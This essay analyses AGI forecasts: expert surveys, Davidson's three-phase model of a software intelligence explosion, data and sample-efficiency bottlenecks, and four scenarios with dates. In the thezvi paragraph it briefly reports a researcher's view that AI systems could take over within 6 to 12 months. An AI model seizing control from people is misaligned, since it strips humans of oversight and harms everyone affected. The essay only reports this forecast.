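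The same people expected much faster progress on software. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey began, the best model could do this for 1.5-hour tasks. If that length doubled every four months, as Anthropic estimates for METR's time horizons, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Even the superforecasters therefore expected the trend to slow.

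The experts' forecasts therefore put about twenty years between a system that can do a day's programming and one that can do every professional job. The survey does not show whether they attributed that gap to missing data, missing ideas or something else.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected to a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A forced choice can hide the views of respondents who expect something different from all three.

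Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the whole field for the research organisation RAND. They found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have all moved earlier, and they consider this agreement a stronger signal than any one method. However, forecasters read each other's work and watch the same tests, so their agreement counts for less than if they had worked independently. Sarma and colleagues also note that hardly any AGI forecasts have reached the date when they can be checked. Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement, since people with similar training at the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

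### Davidson's three phases

The main dispute of 2026 is about how a shortage of data would affect a software intelligence explosion. Researchers also disagree about whether such an explosion will happen at all. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 people rated the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. About 53% gave the argument a better than 40% chance of being broadly correct.

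Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, thinks a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it. He expects AI progress to go through three phases:

1. **Scaling.** Companies keep building larger models and training them on more data until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. **The software intelligence explosion.** AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside data centres. They become much better at AI research, while their other abilities may improve far more slowly.
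3. **Broad deployment.** AI systems learn thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

The first phase ends when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay this. Companies have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide which idea to try next. If practice on one task continues to help little with others, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research process.

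Davidson expects two slowdowns in the second phase. One comes from the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data a company can easily get from experts or their existing work. So far, companies have improved their data mostly by getting closer to this ceiling. They have filtered out bad text, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to copy. Once a system is better than the bankers, it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by spending a long time on each problem. Davidson thinks this will work, since reinforcement learning already produces some such data, but he expects it to be harder than copying experts. He adds that data in many areas is already near the ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

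The other slowdown is what Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with transformers because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about them. If AI systems invent a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. A system that needs many examples to learn something well could therefore match human researchers on the old techniques but fall behind them on the ones it has just invented. It could write the missing tutorials and exercises, or researchers could find ways for it to learn from fewer examples. Either would take time, and avoiding the new technique would also slow progress.

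Davidson argues that progress could still accelerate, because these problems make each step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if the slowdowns made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

This argument fails if the problems get worse at each step. If the first improvement took 12 months as planned, the second took 12 months instead of 6, and the third took 12 months instead of 3, progress would not accelerate. That could happen if checking became harder as AI systems moved further beyond human ability, the evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe. Davidson gives reasons to think that better data remains possible above the ceiling, but he has no measurements of how the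 difficulty grows.

Davidson also assumes that progress would accelerate if data were no obstacle, which the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues did not settle. He says a shortage of computation could very plausibly prevent an explosion, because some improvements in algorithms work only in larger training runs. He therefore concludes only that a lack of data would not prevent one.

### Learning algorithms that transfer

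For the third phase, Davidson relies on his claim that learning algorithms transfer between fields even when trained networks do not. The transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robots. People can learn string theory with brains that evolved among hunters on the savanna. Those brains were not selected for their ability to do physics, whereas a company could try to develop algorithms that transfer.

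He suggests several ways to reach or exceed human sample efficiency. Researchers might improve training or make models much better at learning from their prompts. Models might also produce useful practice material from a small amount of real data. If none of this worked, many copies of AI systems could search for an entirely different approach by trying different ideas at once.

There is good evidence that a learning algorithm developed in one field will work in another, but of these examples, only the human one supports the further claim that it will need little data there. The transformer did transfer to pictures, but CLIP still needed 400 million captioned images, and AlphaZero played millions of games each of chess and Go. Even people may have needed the varied lives of their ancestors to be able to learn from so little.

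### The critics

Reed thinks a shortage of data will interfere with the explosion itself, because AI research is a collection of skills that people learn through experience. In Transformer's account, these include designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. People use much of this knowledge without ever having written it down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed also doubts that an automated researcher would be good at inventing new paradigms, even if it excelled at everything else.

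Davidson replies that AI research is the one job AI companies have complete access to. They can watch their systems fail at it, write tests for the weak points and build practice tasks, and for much of the explosion they will still have human experts to help. This is convincing for work that gives quick results, such as making a training program run faster, but less so for choosing research directions. If a company begins ten large research programmes a year and each takes two years to show its value, after five years it has results from about 30. Today's methods could learn very little from so few examples.

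Patel expects companies to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) in every field. Sceptics add that simulations cannot easily replace these records, because a model has to understand a messy workplace to simulate it accurately, and may need data from that workplace to understand it. Davidson answers that AI systems would have plenty of information about workplaces from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. That information would help with the general features of a job but much less with facts that nobody has recorded.

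Patel and Davidson both think that current methods would need huge amounts of data for each job and that better methods are possible. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone will find one.

Others think that discovery could take a long time. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Transformer reports a similar range among the sceptics, some of whom expect a longer wait. Nobody can reliably forecast when a new idea will arrive. Kepler's third law went unnoticed in published data for 76 years, but sixteenth-century astronomers did not have thousands of AI systems looking for it. How much such systems would help depends on whether they are good at finding new ideas, which is the ability in dispute.

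### A thousand recorded workers

Forethought's example of 1,000 workers who record themselves for four months shows what the two sides are really arguing about. Suppose a person needs *h* years to learn a job, an AI system needs *k* times as much experience, and *n* workers record everything they do. The time needed to collect the data is

t = hk/n.

If people learn the job in 5 years, a system that needs 100 times as much experience as a person requires 500 years of recordings, which 1,000 workers would produce in six months. A system that needs 10,000 times as much requires 50,000 years of recordings, which would take the same workers 50 years.

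| Experience needed, compared with a person | 50 workers | 1,000 workers | 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 weeks | 2 days | Under an hour |
| 100 times | 10 years | 6 months | 2 days |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 years | 50 years | 6 months |

If a model learns inefficiently, a company could make up for it by recording more people in a common job such as bookkeeping, but not in a job that only 50 people in the world can do. Data is therefore most likely to be the limit in rare and highly skilled work, which includes much of AI research and chipmaking.

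Secrecy has the same effect. Davidson expects some firms to refuse to share their records because an AI company could use them to help competitors. He suggests that AI companies could pay more for the records than a firm could earn from them alone, or could train a system that only that firm may use. But if AI needs 100 times as much experience as a human, 20 firms with 50 workers each would wait ten years for separate systems, compared with six months if they pooled their data. Despite such problems, Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

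The very short times in the table are misleading. Two days of recordings from 1,000 people contain five years of work but no project from beginning to end. If it takes three years to find out whether a product succeeded, the recordings have to cover at least three years, however many people take part and however good the learner is. Recordings are also passive observation, so they show only what the workers chose to do and not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

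The value of *k* for today's systems is hard to estimate. Patel's word counts suggest at least 50,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if the rules for training language models efficiently also applied to brains, the best balance between computation and data would require about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. But that figure reflects the most efficient use of computation, not the minimum data a brain-sized network would need to learn. Both figures also concern learning from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal about most jobs and might need far less new data for each one.

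Better methods would shorten the wait because companies can reuse old recordings. Three successive fivefold improvements in sample efficiency would reduce a requirement of 10,000 times human experience to 80 times. If researchers halved the requirement every year while 1,000 workers kept recording, the wait would fall from 50 years to about 3.7, because by then the workers would have produced 3,700 years of recordings and the system would need no more than that. Nobody knows whether sample efficiency is improving that fast, and even Davidson says it is unclear how much it has improved for language models.

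### Four cases and their dates

The limit on progress might be data, pattern-finding, both, or neither. Forecasters rarely say which they assume, so we can match their predicted dates to these cases only loosely.

In the first case, neither is a serious limit, and current methods keep improving as companies add computation and automate research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects something like this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title begins "Q3.5 Timelines Update" and places the intelligence explosion in 2027 "After All". The group's forecasts had moved considerably before then. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier, and the November update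 returned to 2027.

Other forecasters moved to earlier dates that autumn, after METR published a report on progress inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

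These forecasts are mostly about automated AI research, so they imply AGI at about the same date only if Davidson's third phase is also quick. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when coding would be automated. A forecast that extends such a trend reflects a data shortage only if the shortage has already begun to slow the trend.

In the second case, data is the only limit. AI systems automate the parts of research with quick feedback, but companies have to collect data on everything else. Reed expects collecting it to add several years. If automated research arrived between 2027 and 2029, that would suggest AGI in the early or middle 2030s. Progress would be gradual and uneven, with AI mastering one field after another as companies collected the data.

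If pattern-finding is the only limit, the date of AGI depends on when somebody discovers a better learning method. Sutskever's range implies a date between 2030 and 2045. AI would improve slowly at unfamiliar work until the discovery, and then very quickly in many fields at once, because the data would already exist.

In the last case, both limits apply. Researchers first need a new idea, and then companies have to collect data that does not yet exist. The survey dates of 2042, 2047 and 2050 fit this case best.

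| What limits progress | Rough date for AGI | Forecast that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Late 2020s | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| Data | Early or middle 2030s | Reed's delay of several years |
| Pattern-finding | 2030 to 2045 | Sutskever, 2025 |
| Both | 2040s or later | Survey medians of AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute |

A survey date in the 2040s can come from averaging forecasts that disagree, so it does not show that most researchers believe in the last case. If half of them were sure of 2030 and half of 2060, the average would give an even chance of AGI by a date in between that none of them expected. The surveys also use stricter definitions of AGI than most of the other forecasts, which makes their dates later for reasons unrelated to data or ideas.

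The newest disagreement is about whether the trend behind the first case is real. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own work. He finds that the models succeed only on much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He thinks tests favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark the result.

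Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures in the same detail, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend. thezvi drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report on Anthropic. If Naam is right, the first case becomes less likely, but the second and third remain hard to tell apart. Models might do worse on real work because companies have no data on such messy tasks, or because the models apply what they have learned poorly to anything unfamiliar.
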